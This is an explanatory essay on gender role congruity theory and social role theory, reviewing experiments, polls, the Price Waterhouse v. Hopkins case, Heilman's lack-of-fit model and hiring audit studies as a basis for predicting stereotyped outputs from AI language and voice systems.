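# Gender role congruity theory and the prediction of stereotyped outputs from language and voice systems

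## Where do stereotypes about women and men come from?

Gender stereotypes are beliefs, widely shared within a society, about what women and men are like. Researchers who test AI systems for bias now borrow theories about these stereotypes from social psychology. One is role congruity theory, Alice Eagly and Steven Karau's 2002 account of how prejudice arises when the stereotype of a group does not match what a role seems to require. It builds on social role theory, which Eagly had been developing since the early 1980s to explain why the stereotypes have the content they do.

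### The terms

A gender role is the set of expectations that people in a society share about what women and men do and ought to do. Most research sorts the content of gender stereotypes into communion and agency, terms that psychologists took from David Bakan's 1966 work. Communion is concern for others, as in warmth, care and cooperation, and people ascribe it more to women. Agency is self-assertion, as in ambition, dominance and decisiveness, and people ascribe it more to men. Competence is ability, as in being intelligent, skilled or organised. Some researchers treat it as part of agency, but people can think a colleague very able without thinking her assertive.

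A descriptive stereotype is a belief about what members of a group are like, and a prescriptive stereotype is a belief about what they ought to be like. Someone who assumes that a female colleague will remember everybody's birthday holds a descriptive stereotype, while someone who would think less of her, but not of a man, for forgetting holds a prescriptive one. Koenig (2018), in *Comparing Prescriptive and Descriptive Gender Stereotypes About Children, Adults, and the Elderly*, explains that people are often surprised when someone breaks a descriptive stereotype but angry when someone breaks a prescriptive one. Koenig asked American students and online participants how desirable society finds various characteristics in males and females of different ages. For adults, participants said that women should be communal and avoid dominance, and that men should be agentic, independent and interested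 in science and technology, and should avoid seeming weak, emotional or shy. The prescriptions for boys and men were stronger and more numerous than those for girls and women.

### From roles to traits

Social role theory traces stereotypes about women and men to the division of labour, in which they do different jobs and different amounts of unpaid work. In *Evidence for the Social Role Theory of Stereotype Content*, Koenig and Eagly (2014) argue that a role shapes a group's stereotype when the group is overrepresented in it. Nursing can therefore shape the stereotype of women because most nurses are women, even though most women are not nurses.

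Roles require particular behaviour. Anyone who looks after small children has to soothe and feed them, whatever their temperament. People who see the soothing infer that the carer is warm. Psychologists call this correspondent inference, in which people explain an act by a matching trait and give little weight to the situation that called for it. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Eagly gives the example of a student who argues forcefully with a professor, which leads people to conclude that the student is assertive. Because people see far more women than men looking after children, they come to see women in general as warm, including women who have never looked after a child.

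People also apply the traits they have observed in a role to settings where the role is absent, because gender, unlike an occupation, matters wherever people recognise it. A teacher visiting another city has few obligations as a teacher, but people there may still see him as a man. Expectations learned from roles can also become demands. *Stereotypical conceptions of women's roles in contemporary Kyrgyz society* describes how people who see women in caring positions may come to expect them to put family first and keep the peace at home, and may judge those who do otherwise as socially inappropriate. Eagly counts news reports, films and the internet as sources of observation alongside first-hand experience, which is one reason to ask whether the output of AI systems could feed back into human stereotypes.

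None of this explains why women and men hold different roles. Koenig and Eagly state that neither the distribution of roles nor the traits people infer from it is evidence for nature or for nurture.

### Homemakers and employees

Status is an obvious rival explanation, but it could not account for the stereotype that men are more agentic and women more communal. The idea is that people may see men as agentic because men tend to hold the senior posts and give the orders. Eagly and Steffen (1984), in *Gender Stereotypes Stem From the Distribution of Women and Men*, tested this in two experiments with 964 people in all. Each participant read a short description of one employee, such as Phil Moore or Sue Fisher at a bank or a supermarket, with a high-status job title, a low-status one or none, and then rated that person's traits. Participants rated the senior people as more agentic but no less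 communal, and they rated the women as slightly more agentic than the men, the opposite of the stereotype.

Every character in those two experiments had a job. In a third experiment, Eagly and Steffen varied employment by asking 240 people to rate an average woman or an average man described as employed full-time, as caring for a home and children, or with no occupation mentioned.

| Person rated | Communion (1–5) | Agency (1–5) |
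|---|---|---|
| Woman, no occupation given | 3.81 | 3.00 |
| Man, no occupation given | 3.03 | 3.46 |
| Woman, homemaker | 4.22 | 3.02 |
| Man, homemaker | 4.11 | 2.90 |
| Woman, employed full-time | 3.31 | 3.69 |
| Man, employed full-time | 3.39 | 3.40 |

Participants gave the familiar stereotype when they were not told a person's occupation. Once they knew it, the gap in communion between women and men nearly disappeared, and they rated the male homemaker higher on communion than the average woman. They also estimated the chance of working full-time at about 57 per cent for the average woman and 80 per cent for the average man, so they had the uneven distribution of employment in mind, as the theory requires.

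Two results fit this account less well. The average man scored lower on communion than the employed man, although participants thought him very likely to be employed. Participants also rated employed women as more agentic than employed men, as they had in the earlier experiments. Eagly and Steffen ran two more experiments to explain this second result. Participants rated employed mothers as no more agentic than other employed women, so credit for handling both a job and a family did not seem to explain it. Choice was a better explanation. Participants thought employed women were less likely than employed men to be working out of necessity, and when the description stated that the person worked by choice, the woman and the man scored almost the same on agency (3.86 and 3.85). Correspondent inference theory predicts this, because people infer character more readily from acts that seem freely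 chosen.

The ratings in the table may instead reflect what psychologists call shifting standards, with participants judging an employed woman very assertive *for a woman*. Bosak, Sczesny and Eagly, in *Communion and Agency Judgments of Women and Men*, repeated the design with 256 people in Chicago. Some used ordinary rating scales. Others estimated the person's score on a personality test from 0 to 100, with 50 as the average for the whole population, which leaves no room for a separate female standard. On the test-score measure, participants judged men more agentic than women in every role. The choice of scale made no such difference for communion, and participants rated male and female homemakers equally communal on both. However, they judged employed women more communal than employed men, which Eagly and Steffen had not found. Bosak and colleagues suggest that people no longer associate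 "employee" with a single kind of work and now picture women and men in different jobs. The 1984 result is therefore decent evidence about communion but much weaker evidence about agency.

### Giving a group new roles

Koenig and Eagly measured stereotypes of groups and of occupations separately, then checked whether they matched. They also studied groups not defined by gender, such as Hispanics, senior citizens, the rich and high school dropouts.

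Koenig and Eagly first asked people to name occupations in which they had seen disproportionately many members of a given group. The answers largely agreed with US labour statistics. For the 14 groups that could be checked, the group's share of its typical occupations was on average 1.93 times its share of all employed people. White women, for example, made up about 38 per cent of the employed and 77 per cent of the workers in their typical occupations. Three further samples, totalling 884 people, then rated groups and occupations on the same traits. The correlation between a group's stereotype and the average rating of its typical occupations was .71 to .73 for communion and .87 to .90 for agency and competence, which formed a single cluster in these ratings. When Koenig and Eagly paired groups with occupations at random, the correlations fell to about zero.

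This reasoning could be circular, since people may think nurses are warm only because they think women are warm. Koenig and Eagly addressed this by removing the job titles. In one study they used ratings of the behaviours that go with each role, and in another they profiled each occupation using ratings of six broad types of vocational interest. The correlations for agency and competence stayed at about .8, while those for communion dropped to a little over .5. Koenig and Eagly suspect that the drop occurred because formal job descriptions list tasks and leave out the social side of the work. That is plausible, but the drop also makes circularity harder to rule out for communion than for agency.

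Correlations cannot establish whether roles shape stereotypes or stereotypes shape roles, so the last study varied the roles that participants expected groups to hold. Koenig and Eagly told 623 people online that, according to demographers, a group would become especially common in certain occupations within 25 to 30 years. Each of the six groups (Asians, Hispanics, Black women, Black men, White women and White men) was given either another group's typical roles or, as a control, its own. For example, a participant might read that White men would be overrepresented among teachers, homemakers and nurses. Participants then rated how society would typically see the group in 2040.

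Ratings of communion and agency followed the roles that each group held. On a seven-point scale, White men scored 2.96 for communion and 4.92 for agency in their present roles, but 4.64 and 2.94 in White women's roles, nearly reversing the two scores. White women's agency score rose from 3.04 to 4.52 when they took over White men's roles. Across all six groups, the effect size (partial eta squared) was between .16 and .21 for future roles, compared with .03 or .04 for group identity.

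This result is striking, but the test was artificial. Koenig and Eagly concede that participants had little besides the roles to go on, and the participants were predicting a stereotype rather than forming one. In real life, Koenig and Eagly expect change to be slow, because people treat the first few entrants to a role as exceptions. Roles are probably not the only source of stereotypes. *Role, Status or Cooperation*, in the magazine Contexts, describes later experiments by the same two psychologists in which people read about fictional groups, such as warriors and caretakers. The readers also drew on a group's status and cooperativeness.

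Koenig and Eagly add that new roles change a stereotype only if they demand different behaviour from the old ones. A woman who leaves full-time care of her own children to teach other people's has changed her role a great deal, but both roles call for caring behaviour, so observers have no reason to think women less communal.

### Seven decades of polls

American women's labour-force participation rose from 32 per cent in 1950 to 57 per cent in 2018, so stereotypes about women and men could have changed too. To test whether they did, Eagly, Nater and colleagues (2020) combined 16 nationally representative US polls of 30,093 adults, conducted between 1946 and 2018, in *Gender stereotypes have changed*. In each poll, respondents judged whether particular traits were truer of women, truer of men or equally true of both.

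Eagly and colleagues found that, among respondents who saw a difference in communion, the share who chose women as the more communal sex rose from 54 per cent in 1946 to 83 per cent in 1989 and 97 per cent in 2018. Men's lead in agency did not change significantly; averaged over the polls, 32 per cent of those who saw a difference chose women. Belief that the sexes are equally competent rose from 25 per cent in 1946 to 70 per cent in 2018. Among those who saw a difference in intelligence, the share choosing women rose from a minority of 34 per cent to a majority of 65 per cent, though few people still see a difference. In 2018, Eagly reports for SPSP, 86 per cent of respondents called the sexes equally intelligent, 9 per cent chose women and 5 per cent chose men.

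Eagly and colleagues explain the pattern by the kind of work women went into. Much of it required social skills or helping others, and women who entered medicine or management often clustered in fields like paediatrics or human resources. Observers therefore saw much new evidence that women are capable and caring, but less that they are dominant. Social role theory would suggest this explanation, but it remains an interpretation because the polls did not record what respondents had observed.

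The competence trend held up in every check that Eagly and colleagues ran. The communion trend is less secure. It lost statistical significance when they controlled for the move from face-to-face interviews to telephone and then online polling. The communal items also changed, from handling people well, politeness and unselfishness in 1946 to affection, compassion, sensitivity and emotion in 2018. This change may explain some of the rise from 54 to 97 per cent. All the polls were also American.

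Researchers who predict bias from a stereotype of women need to specify the stereotype and the period it comes from. A researcher who expects people to rate women as less intelligent than men is relying on beliefs from 1946. Recent polls suggest that people see a large difference between women and men in warmth and a smaller one in ambition and dominance, while most see none in ability. A test that groups ambition and ability together as "competence" could miss a real difference or attribute it to the wrong trait. The stereotype is even harder to date when a system was trained on writing from many periods.

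Developers train a language model on a vast body of human text to predict how a passage continues, and then train it further to give the kind of answer that people prefer. An audio language model also learns from speech and takes in sound directly, so it has access to the speaker's voice as well as the words.

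## What does role congruity theory claim?

Recent polls suggest that Americans see women as warmer than men and just as able. Yet *Women at Work* (Heilman, Caleo and Manzi, 2023) reports that women hold about 40 per cent of management posts in the United States and only 10 per cent of chief executive posts in the S&P 500. *Role congruity theory of prejudice toward female leaders* (Eagly and Karau, 2002) offers an explanation of how people can think well of women and still hold them back.

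### Prejudice without dislike

Psychologists long treated prejudice as a kind of hostility. Gordon Allport, whose 1954 book *The Nature of Prejudice* shaped the field, defined it as "antipathy based upon a faulty and inflexible generalization". Later researchers mostly kept hostility in the definition but dropped the requirement that the belief be false, because a stereotype can be true on average and still mislead about a particular person.

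Koenig (2007), in *Testing and Extending Role Congruity Theory of Prejudice*, a dissertation that Eagly supervised, points out that this definition fits women badly. People generally evaluate women more favourably than men (the women-are-wonderful effect), yet women still face discrimination. The definition also fits Asian Americans badly, since the stereotype of them includes competence.

Eagly and Karau argue that prejudice depends on how well the stereotype of a group matches the role that a member of the group holds or wants. Someone who sincerely believes that women are kind and considerate, and that running a company takes toughness, will tend to favour a man for the job, even though neither belief is unflattering to women. An unflattering stereotype can also help a candidate. For example, people who think a group is aggressive may consider its members well suited to guarding a nightclub.

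In role congruity theory, prejudice means evaluating someone less favourably in a given role than a person whose group seems to match the role. The evaluation need not be negative. A manager who rates two applicants as good, but rates the woman slightly lower because she is a woman, counts as prejudiced. Many people would call that bias and keep "prejudice" for something nastier, so the word has a weaker meaning here than it did for Allport.

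Under this definition, nobody can detect prejudice from a single rating. Koenig distinguishes comparing women with men in the same role from comparing women in one role with women in another. The second comparison removes any general tendency to like or dislike women. People who rate women below men as engineers may rate women lower in every role, but if they also rate women above men as nurses, general dislike cannot be the reason.

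### Two forms of prejudice

Eagly and Karau describe two forms of prejudice against women as leaders, and they correspond to descriptive and prescriptive stereotypes.

The descriptive form concerns whether a woman seems suited to leadership. An evaluator considering her for a leadership post applies the stereotype of women to her and assumes that she is more communal than agentic. The evaluator also sees leaders as mainly agentic, and because of this mismatch expects her to do the job less well than a man would. If she is in fact highly agentic, that helps her only if the evaluator notices it and gives it enough weight against the stereotype. Koenig, Eagly and colleagues (2011), in *Are Leader Stereotypes Masculine?*, write that these low expectations lead to biased judgements of her performance, which in turn lead to discrimination.

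The prescriptive form concerns behaviour. Suppose the woman gets the post and leads as the role demands, giving orders and pressing her case. Her agency is no longer in doubt, but many people think women should be communal and not domineering, so they admire her less as a woman for the behaviour that makes her a good leader. A man who behaves the same way meets the expectations for both leaders and men. Koenig expects people to give such a woman credit for filling the role but also to disapprove of her for breaking the norm.

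A woman therefore cannot avoid this prejudice by changing her style. If she is gentle, she confirms the belief that she is not suited to leadership, but if she is forceful, she risks being disliked. Eagly and Karau conclude that women find it harder than men do to become leaders and to succeed in the role.

### Ann Hopkins

The standard example of the prescriptive form is a 1980s lawsuit brought by Ann Hopkins, a senior manager in the Washington office of the accounting firm Price Waterhouse. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), she was the only woman among the 88 people proposed for partnership in 1982, when 7 of the firm's 662 partners were women. She had played a key part in winning a State Department contract that the partners in her office valued at $25 million, and the trial judge found that no other candidate that year had a comparable record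 of securing major contracts. The firm admitted 47 of the candidates and put Hopkins's candidacy on hold. The partners in her office later declined to propose her again.

Her agency was clear. A client at the State Department praised her as "strong and forthright". But one partner at her firm called her "macho", another thought she had "overcompensated for being a woman", and a third recommended a course at charm school. When several partners complained about her swearing, a colleague suggested that they minded only because a lady was doing it. Thomas Beyer, the partner who explained the decision to her, advised her to "walk more femininely, talk more femininely, dress more femininely", wear make-up and jewellery, and have her hair styled.

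In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins*, her own account of the case, Hopkins (2005) recalls that Beyer had led the effort to nominate her, and writes that she never worked for anyone she respected more professionally. He may have been passing on what he thought other partners wanted. Either way, a person can apply a prescriptive stereotype to a woman while thinking very highly of her, as we would expect from the theory.

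The Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower courts had applied too strict a standard of proof to the firm, but most of the justices accepted that remarks based on stereotypes could be evidence of discrimination. Justice Brennan, writing for four of them, said that women in such jobs faced a "catch 22", losing out whether or not they were aggressive. In 1990 the trial judge again found against the firm and ordered it to admit her as a partner. She returned early the next year.

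The Hopkins case is weaker evidence for the theory than its fame suggests. Partners had told Hopkins to improve her relations with staff long before she came up for partnership, and both her supporters and her opponents thought she was sometimes too harsh. The trial judge found that the firm had not invented this complaint. The firm had promoted some men to partner who also lacked interpersonal skills, but the judge thought those men had strengths that she did not. Susan Fiske, the social psychologist who testified for Hopkins, thought stereotyping had probably influenced the process, because Hopkins was the only woman in the pool and the evaluations were so subjective. But Fiske admitted that she could not be certain whether any particular remark came from a stereotype. That would require a comparison with an otherwise identical male candidate, and real cases seldom include one.

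Both forms of prejudice were also present at the firm. In earlier years, one partner had repeatedly said he could not take any woman seriously as a candidate, which is a blunt example of the descriptive form. Koenig links descriptive stereotypes mainly with people trying to enter a role and prescriptive stereotypes mainly with people already in one. This is a useful rule of thumb, but anyone up for promotion, as Hopkins was, already holds one role while trying to enter another.

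### When to expect more prejudice

If prejudice comes from a mismatch, a larger mismatch should produce more prejudice. Koenig, Eagly and colleagues restate the conditions under which women leaders should therefore face more or less of it.

| Condition | More prejudice expected | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Field | In fields that people think of as masculine | Leading in nursing, primary teaching or librarianship seems to call for more communion |
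| Rank | In top posts | Men hold most of them, so people picture the job as more agentic |
| Perceiver's sex | When men do the judging | Men have less experience of female managers, and men as a group gain by keeping the posts |
| Culture | In countries where few women lead | People there have had less reason to revise a masculine picture of leaders |
| Period | In earlier decades | Fewer women led, and good management meant giving orders more than working through teams |

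Most of the reasons in the table depend on how people picture the leader. The exception is men's interest in keeping leadership posts for themselves, which would give them a motive to prefer male leaders even if women matched the role perfectly. A finding that men judge women leaders more harshly than women do is therefore compatible with the theory but does not strongly support it.

The conditions also tend to occur together. An army general holds a high rank in a masculine field, and the people who decide on promotions are mostly men. If people are more prejudiced against female generals than against female head teachers, the comparison cannot show which condition is responsible.

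The mismatch can shrink if people change their views of either women or leaders. The polls described earlier found no significant fall in the extent to which people see men as more agentic than women, so views of leaders seem more likely to change. Koenig and colleagues argue that leader roles could be growing less masculine while stereotypes of women and men stay much the same.

### Any group, any role

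Eagly and Diekman (2005), in *What is the Problem?*, extended this reasoning beyond women and leadership by locating prejudice at the intersection of stereotypes and social roles. Members of any group can face prejudice in a role that seems to require traits their group is thought to lack, and the same people may face none in a different role.

Age is one example. In *The Effect of Context on the Silver Ceiling*, Diekman and Hirnisey (2007) ran three studies of hiring decisions. Participants thought older workers were less adaptable than younger ones, and they preferred the younger applicant more strongly when the company was changing quickly than when it was stable.

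People with a mental illness face prejudice in almost every occupation, which seems to contradict the theory's claim that prejudice depends on context. Koenig argues that the stereotype of them includes being unpredictable, irresponsible and incompetent, and hardly any job calls for those traits. On this view the prejudice does depend on context, but nearly all contexts are bad ones. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to distinguish from Allport's older account in this case. Evidence could distinguish them only if it showed that people judge someone with a mental illness less harshly for the few roles that fit the stereotype better.

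The theory also implies that men should be at a disadvantage when they apply for jobs such as nursing or nursery teaching, because people think these jobs require warmth and care, which are not part of the stereotype of men. This implication is important for testing the theory because it would not follow from an account based on low regard for women. Koenig notes that researchers have studied men in such jobs much less than women in masculine ones.

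According to social role theory, a group's roles shape its stereotype. The extension adds that this stereotype then makes the group's members seem unsuited to roles with different demands. *The Vicious Cycle Linking Stereotypes and Social Roles* describes the resulting loop for sex, race and age.

### The match in numbers

The calculation below shows how the disadvantage can shift from one group to the other. It uses invented ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap between a group and a role is the absolute difference in their agency ratings plus the absolute difference in their communion ratings.

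| (invented ratings) | Agency | Communion | Gap from leader role | Gap from nurse role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader role | 6 | 3 | | |
| Nurse role | 4 | 6 | | |
| Stereotype of men | 5.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Stereotype of women | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 1 |

Women differ from the leader role by 1.5 in agency and 2.5 in communion, a total of 4. Men differ from it by 0.5 and 1, a total of 1.5. Women are therefore 2.5 points further from the leader role, and the theory predicts prejudice against them. Men are 2.5 points further from the nurse role, so there the theory predicts prejudice against men. The stereotypes are the same in both cases and only the role has changed. Adding each group's two ratings gives a crude measure of regard, on which women score slightly higher, with 10 against 9.5. Women are thus better regarded but further from the leader role, which is the puzzle the theory was meant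 to solve.

The same numbers can illustrate the prescriptive form. Suppose they also describe what people think women and men ought to be like, and that a woman and a man both lead exactly as the role requires, with agency at 6 and communion at 3. Both match the role, but her behaviour is 4 points from the ideal for women, the same distance as between the stereotype of women and the role. His behaviour is only 1.5 points from the ideal for men.

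This way of counting assumes that having too much of a trait is as bad as having too little, which may not be true. More than half of women's gap from the leader role comes from being *too* communal, and an employer might see no harm in a leader who is warmer than necessary. If only shortfalls count, the gaps from the leader role become 0.5 for men and 1.5 for women, and those from the nurse role become 2 for men and 0.5 for women. Women are still at a disadvantage as leaders and men as nurses, but women's disadvantage as leaders falls from 2.5 points to 1.

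Whether to count every difference from the leader role or only shortfalls matters when stereotypes change. If people come to see women as still more communal, as the American polls suggest they have, the rating might rise from 5.5 to 6.5. Women's gap from the leader role would then grow from 4 to 5 if every difference counts, so a more flattering stereotype would leave them worse off. The gap would stay the same if only shortfalls count. Eagly and Karau's principle that prejudice follows from mismatch doesn't specify which method is right, so a researcher who wants a numerical prediction has to choose. Koenig compared groups and occupations on a whole set of traits, using a correlation to measure how closely the two sets of ratings agree.

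### Heilman's lack-of-fit model

Madeline Heilman, an organisational psychologist, had proposed a similar idea in 1983. In her lack-of-fit model, evaluators compare the attributes they ascribe to a person with those they think a job requires. They expect the person to succeed if the two fit well and to fail if they don't, and these expectations influence their other judgements of the person. In *Description and Prescription*, Heilman (2001) added that a woman who succeeds at "man's work" has shown that she fits the job but violates prescriptive stereotypes, which are beliefs about what a woman should be.

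Heilman's model and role congruity theory make much the same predictions about a woman seeking a senior post, so an experiment that finds bias against her will usually support both. Researchers working with Eagly have disagreed about which is more general. Koenig's dissertation calls Heilman's model narrower because it deals only with gender, and mainly with women managers. Four years later, Koenig, Eagly and colleagues called it broader because it applies to an individual's fit with any job, and a mismatch between women and leadership is only one kind of poor fit. Each description is fair to the version it refers to. Heilman's model began with a wider range of jobs, and Eagly and her colleagues have extended role congruity theory to a wider range of groups.

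Heilman explains how evaluators can keep their low expectations of a woman even after seeing her work. They can interpret the same behaviour differently in women and men. Frequent telephone calls may look like slacking in a woman but productivity in a man, and a delayed decision may look passive in her but prudent in him. If her success is too plain to deny, they can credit her team, her mentor or a diversity programme. Vague standards make this easier, because sales figures are harder to dispute than whether a boss is "inspiring". Role congruity theory predicts that evaluators will be biased against a woman in a mismatched role, and Heilman adds that the bias will be worst where the evidence about her is ambiguous.

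The two forms of prejudice therefore need different remedies. Clear criteria and a structured procedure should help when evaluators doubt a woman's competence, because they leave less room for distortion. Heilman expects them to help much less when evaluators already consider a woman competent and dislike her for it. More accurate information about her performance would only confirm that she had broken the norm.

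Role congruity theory also explains where the stereotypes come from, because it rests on social role theory. It therefore predicts that the bias should fade when the roles that women and men hold change, or when people come to picture a role differently. Heilman's model originally took the stereotypes largely as given, but Heilman and colleagues now also trace them to the roles that women and men have traditionally held. Role congruity theory has the further advantage of applying beyond gender, to age or mental illness, for which Heilman did not develop her model.

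Both accounts may treat the female stereotype as more flattering than it is. *Behind Closed Doors*, an article in the journal Organization Science, argues that people also hold an "uncommunal" stereotype of women, which theories of this kind leave out. The stereotype is old, and the article quotes a dramatist's complaint about women's "hypocrisies" and "subtle wiles". Someone who holds it can attribute a woman's success to such behavior. This bears on the prescriptive form. Heilman reports that people describe successful women managers as selfish, bitter and deceitful, and explains this as punishment for breaking a norm. If the uncommunal stereotype is as common as the article suggests, some of that distrust may have existed before the women broke any norm.

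## Does the theory predict how people treat women and men at work?

Role congruity theory depends on three linked claims. The first is that people picture leaders, or engineers, as having traits that they ascribe more to men. The second is that people therefore think women less suited to those roles, and the third is that employers act on that judgement. Psychologists have good evidence for the first claim and mixed evidence for the second. Economists and sociologists have found a pattern in real hiring that fits the third, although other theories predict it too.

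### Do people picture leaders as men?

In 1973 the psychologist Virginia Schein published a study in which American men rated either successful middle managers, men in general or women in general on 92 traits. Ratings of the managers resembled those of men far more than those of women. Koenig and colleagues pooled 40 studies of this design in a 2011 meta-analysis. They measured resemblance with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged .62 between men and leaders and .25 between women and leaders.

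| Ratings included | Women and leaders | Men and leaders |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | .25 | .62 |
| Male raters | .11 | .63 |
| Female raters | .37 | .58 |
| Moderate-status leaders | .26 | .60 |
| High-status leaders | .13 | .82 |
| Raters in Western countries | .27 | .60 |
| Raters in Eastern countries | .09 | .68 |

This table includes several of the conditions under which Eagly and Karau expected more prejudice. The clearest result is that men see less resemblance between women and leaders than women do. For high-status posts, the perceived resemblance between men and leaders rose significantly, while the drop for women could be due to chance. Either change would put women at a disadvantage relative to men. But only three samples rated high-status leaders and only six came from Eastern countries, so I would not rely heavily on those rows.

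Schein's method measures how similar two stereotypes are but does not identify which traits make them similar. In 22 other studies, participants rated leaders on separate scales for agency and communion. Leaders scored 1.55 standard deviations higher on agency than on communion, though the gap was only 0.75 for leaders in education. Koenig and colleagues found signs that small studies with large effects had inflated the overall gap, which fell to 1.15 after a correction. In another seven studies, participants rated jobs on one seven-point scale from feminine to masculine, with 4 as neutral. Leadership jobs averaged about 4.9, but people did not see all of them as masculine. They rated boat captains as very masculine and head librarians as feminine.

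People came to see leaders as less masculine between the 1970s and the 2000s in all three groups of studies. In the studies using Schein's method, participants came to see leaders as more similar to women but no less similar to men. Participants in the other studies answered questions only about leaders, so a change in how people see women cannot explain the trend there. People seem to have added warmth and understanding to their idea of a leader while keeping the agentic traits.

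Social role theory suggests one possible cause, that people saw more women in charge. Koenig and colleagues tested this by comparing the ratings with the share of managers in each country who were women around the time of the study. The share did not reliably predict how masculine leaders seemed. The researchers also mention changes in management itself, such as a greater emphasis on teamwork, but their data cannot settle which explanation is right.

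### Does a poor match lower a candidate's ratings?

A masculine picture of leaders harms women only if people use it when judging candidates. In her 2007 dissertation, Koenig tested whether the match between a group and a role predicts how people rate that group's members. In the first of three studies, 160 students acted as careers counsellors. Each read about a man, a woman and a third person with a history of mental illness, then judged them for several occupations. Some occupations, such as stockbroker, called for agency, and others, such as speech therapist, called for communion.

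| Average rating | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability for agentic jobs | 3.15 | 3.77 |
| Suitability for communal jobs | 4.75 | 4.53 |
| Likeability in agentic jobs | 4.63 | 4.68 |
| Likeability in communal jobs | 5.59 | 5.37 |

Participants thought the woman was less suited than the man to the agentic jobs, but they liked the two about equally in those jobs. The theory describes this kind of prejudice without dislike. The man's disadvantage in communal jobs was smaller and less consistent. It was significant for only one set of jobs, and only when the woman had mentioned having diabetes and the man had mentioned being adopted, details that should not have mattered.

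Koenig also used how closely each group matched each job to predict the ratings. She calculated the match from an earlier session, in which students, including most of these participants, had rated the groups and the occupations on the same traits. Across ten occupations, the average correlation between match and suitability was .37. It rose to .53 when participants had to rank the three candidates by likely success, perhaps because they could no longer rate everyone as equally good.

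She then compared two predictors of rank and suitability: match and how flattering the group's stereotype was. The stereotype of women was more flattering than that of men, averaging 1.75 against 0.60 on a scale from −3 to +3. A better match predicted a higher rank, while a more flattering stereotype predicted a lower one. This is some evidence for role congruity theory over accounts based on hostility, but it depends on the rankings, because neither match nor flattery significantly predicted suitability in this analysis.

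Match might also be a proxy for something else, such as participants' knowledge of who usually does each job, so Koenig ran two experiments that tried to change the match directly.

In the first experiment, a national sample of Americans considered a young man or woman for a job as a doctor, a history professor or a retail manager. The job description stressed either agentic traits, such as being competitive and dominant, or communal ones, such as being warm and supportive. If mismatch causes prejudice, the woman should do relatively better under the communal description.

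Participants preferred the man for the retail manager job when the description was agentic and had no clear preference when it was communal. The overall pattern was weak (p = .09), as chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 9 times in 100. Men judging doctors and professors also followed the prediction. Women judging professors did the reverse, rating the man as more suited to the job when it called for kindness and nurturing.

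A bigger problem with this experiment is that Koenig excluded half the sample because it showed no effect. She had used two pairs of photographs, and the predicted effect did not appear at all among the 331 people who saw one of the pairs. Reporting results for only the remaining 327 makes the support for the theory look stronger than it was.

The second experiment tried to change which part of a stereotype people had in mind. Before judging a male candidate, the 101 students in the analysis memorised sentences about men, such as one who loves skydiving or one who forgot to call his mother on her birthday. When the candidate was female, they memorised similar sentences about women. For doctors and professors, students rated the women more suitable whichever sentences they had read. For novelists, female students' ratings partly fit the theory and male students' ratings contradicted it. Koenig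 thought these effects were perhaps too weak and inconsistent to count as evidence for the theory.

The experiments may not have changed the match enough. People already have firm ideas about what doctors do, and one sentence about skydiving may not change anyone's idea of men. Koenig cites experiments by Laurie Rudman and Peter Glick that used a vaguer job, computer lab manager. When the job called for ambition and technical skill, participants marked down women who came across as communal. When it also called for helpfulness and sensitivity, they marked down women who came across as agentic. This suggests that the job description matters, and the second result looks like the prescriptive form of prejudice. But Rudman and Glick also varied the applicants' personalities, so their results do not isolate the effect of being a woman or a man. There is reasonable laboratory evidence that match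 correlates with ratings, but little that it causes them.

### What happens to real applications?

Audit experiments study real employers' decisions, whereas participants in a laboratory know that nobody will get the job. Researchers send employers otherwise equivalent applications from fictitious women and men, assigning the applicant's gender at random. They then compare how often women and men receive a callback, such as an invitation to interview.

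In *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, Galos and Coppock (2023) reanalysed 57 of these experiments. On average, being a woman raised the chance of a callback by 1.2 percentage points. They attach little importance to that figure because it depends on which jobs researchers studied. An average over many nursing jobs and few engineering jobs would make employers appear to favour women.

They instead broke the experiments down by occupation, which gave 298 separate estimates, and compared each with the occupation's gender composition, the share of its workers who are women. Women did better relative to men as that share rose. Galos and Coppock call this relationship the gender gradient and estimate it as a straight line:

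effect of being a woman, in percentage points = −3.02 + 8.15 × share of women

The line predicts a disadvantage for women of 3.02 points in an occupation with no women and an advantage of 5.13 points in an all-female one. Where 20 per cent of workers are women, it predicts a disadvantage of 1.39 points. If employers there called back 20 per cent of the men who applied, they would call back about 18.6 per cent of the women. Where 90 per cent of workers are women, it predicts an advantage of about 4.3 points.

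The line crosses zero at 3.02 ÷ 8.15, or about 37 per cent women. If employers simply favoured whichever sex was in the majority, it would cross at 50 per cent, but women already have an advantage of about 1 point there, possibly because employers slightly favour women in general. That would raise the whole line without changing its slope. Role congruity theory predicts the slope but not where the line crosses zero.

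*Errata On Galos and Coppock (2023)* lists five small corrections, none of which overturns the gradient. For example, the predicted advantage for women at one end of the line exceeds the predicted disadvantage at the other by 2.11 points, not 2.10.

The estimate also stayed between 7.5 and 8.7 points when Galos and Coppock controlled for country, year or study. A single experiment is usually too small to detect the gradient. Only 7 of the 37 studies that covered enough occupations to estimate it found a significant result, so a researcher who read the studies one at a time could easily conclude that gender composition made no difference.

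The gradient predicts averages much better than individual cases. In the model, true effects vary around the line with an estimated standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If those differences are normally distributed, as the model assumes, employers would favour women in roughly a third of cases where 20 per cent of workers are women.

### Is the pattern the same everywhere?

The gradient combines a bias against women and a bias against men, which seem to have changed differently over time. *On the trajectory of discrimination* (Schaerer et al., 2023) combined 85 audits covering 361,645 applications between 1976 and 2020. Bias against women in male-typed and mixed jobs declined and had disappeared by 2009, after which employers may have slightly favoured women. Bias against men in female-typed jobs stayed about the same throughout. Schaerer and colleagues also asked 312 scientists and 499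 members of the public to predict the results. Both groups expected bias against women to fall but overestimated how much would remain.

The disappearance of bias against women that Schaerer and colleagues describe can be consistent with the 3-point disadvantage that Galos and Coppock predict for women in an all-male occupation. Schaerer and colleagues group male-typed and mixed jobs together, and many of those jobs may lie near the point on the gradient where neither sex is favored. The gradient can also remain after bias against women disappears, as long as employers still prefer women for jobs such as nursing. It is uncertain how large a disadvantage women now face in the most male-dominated jobs.

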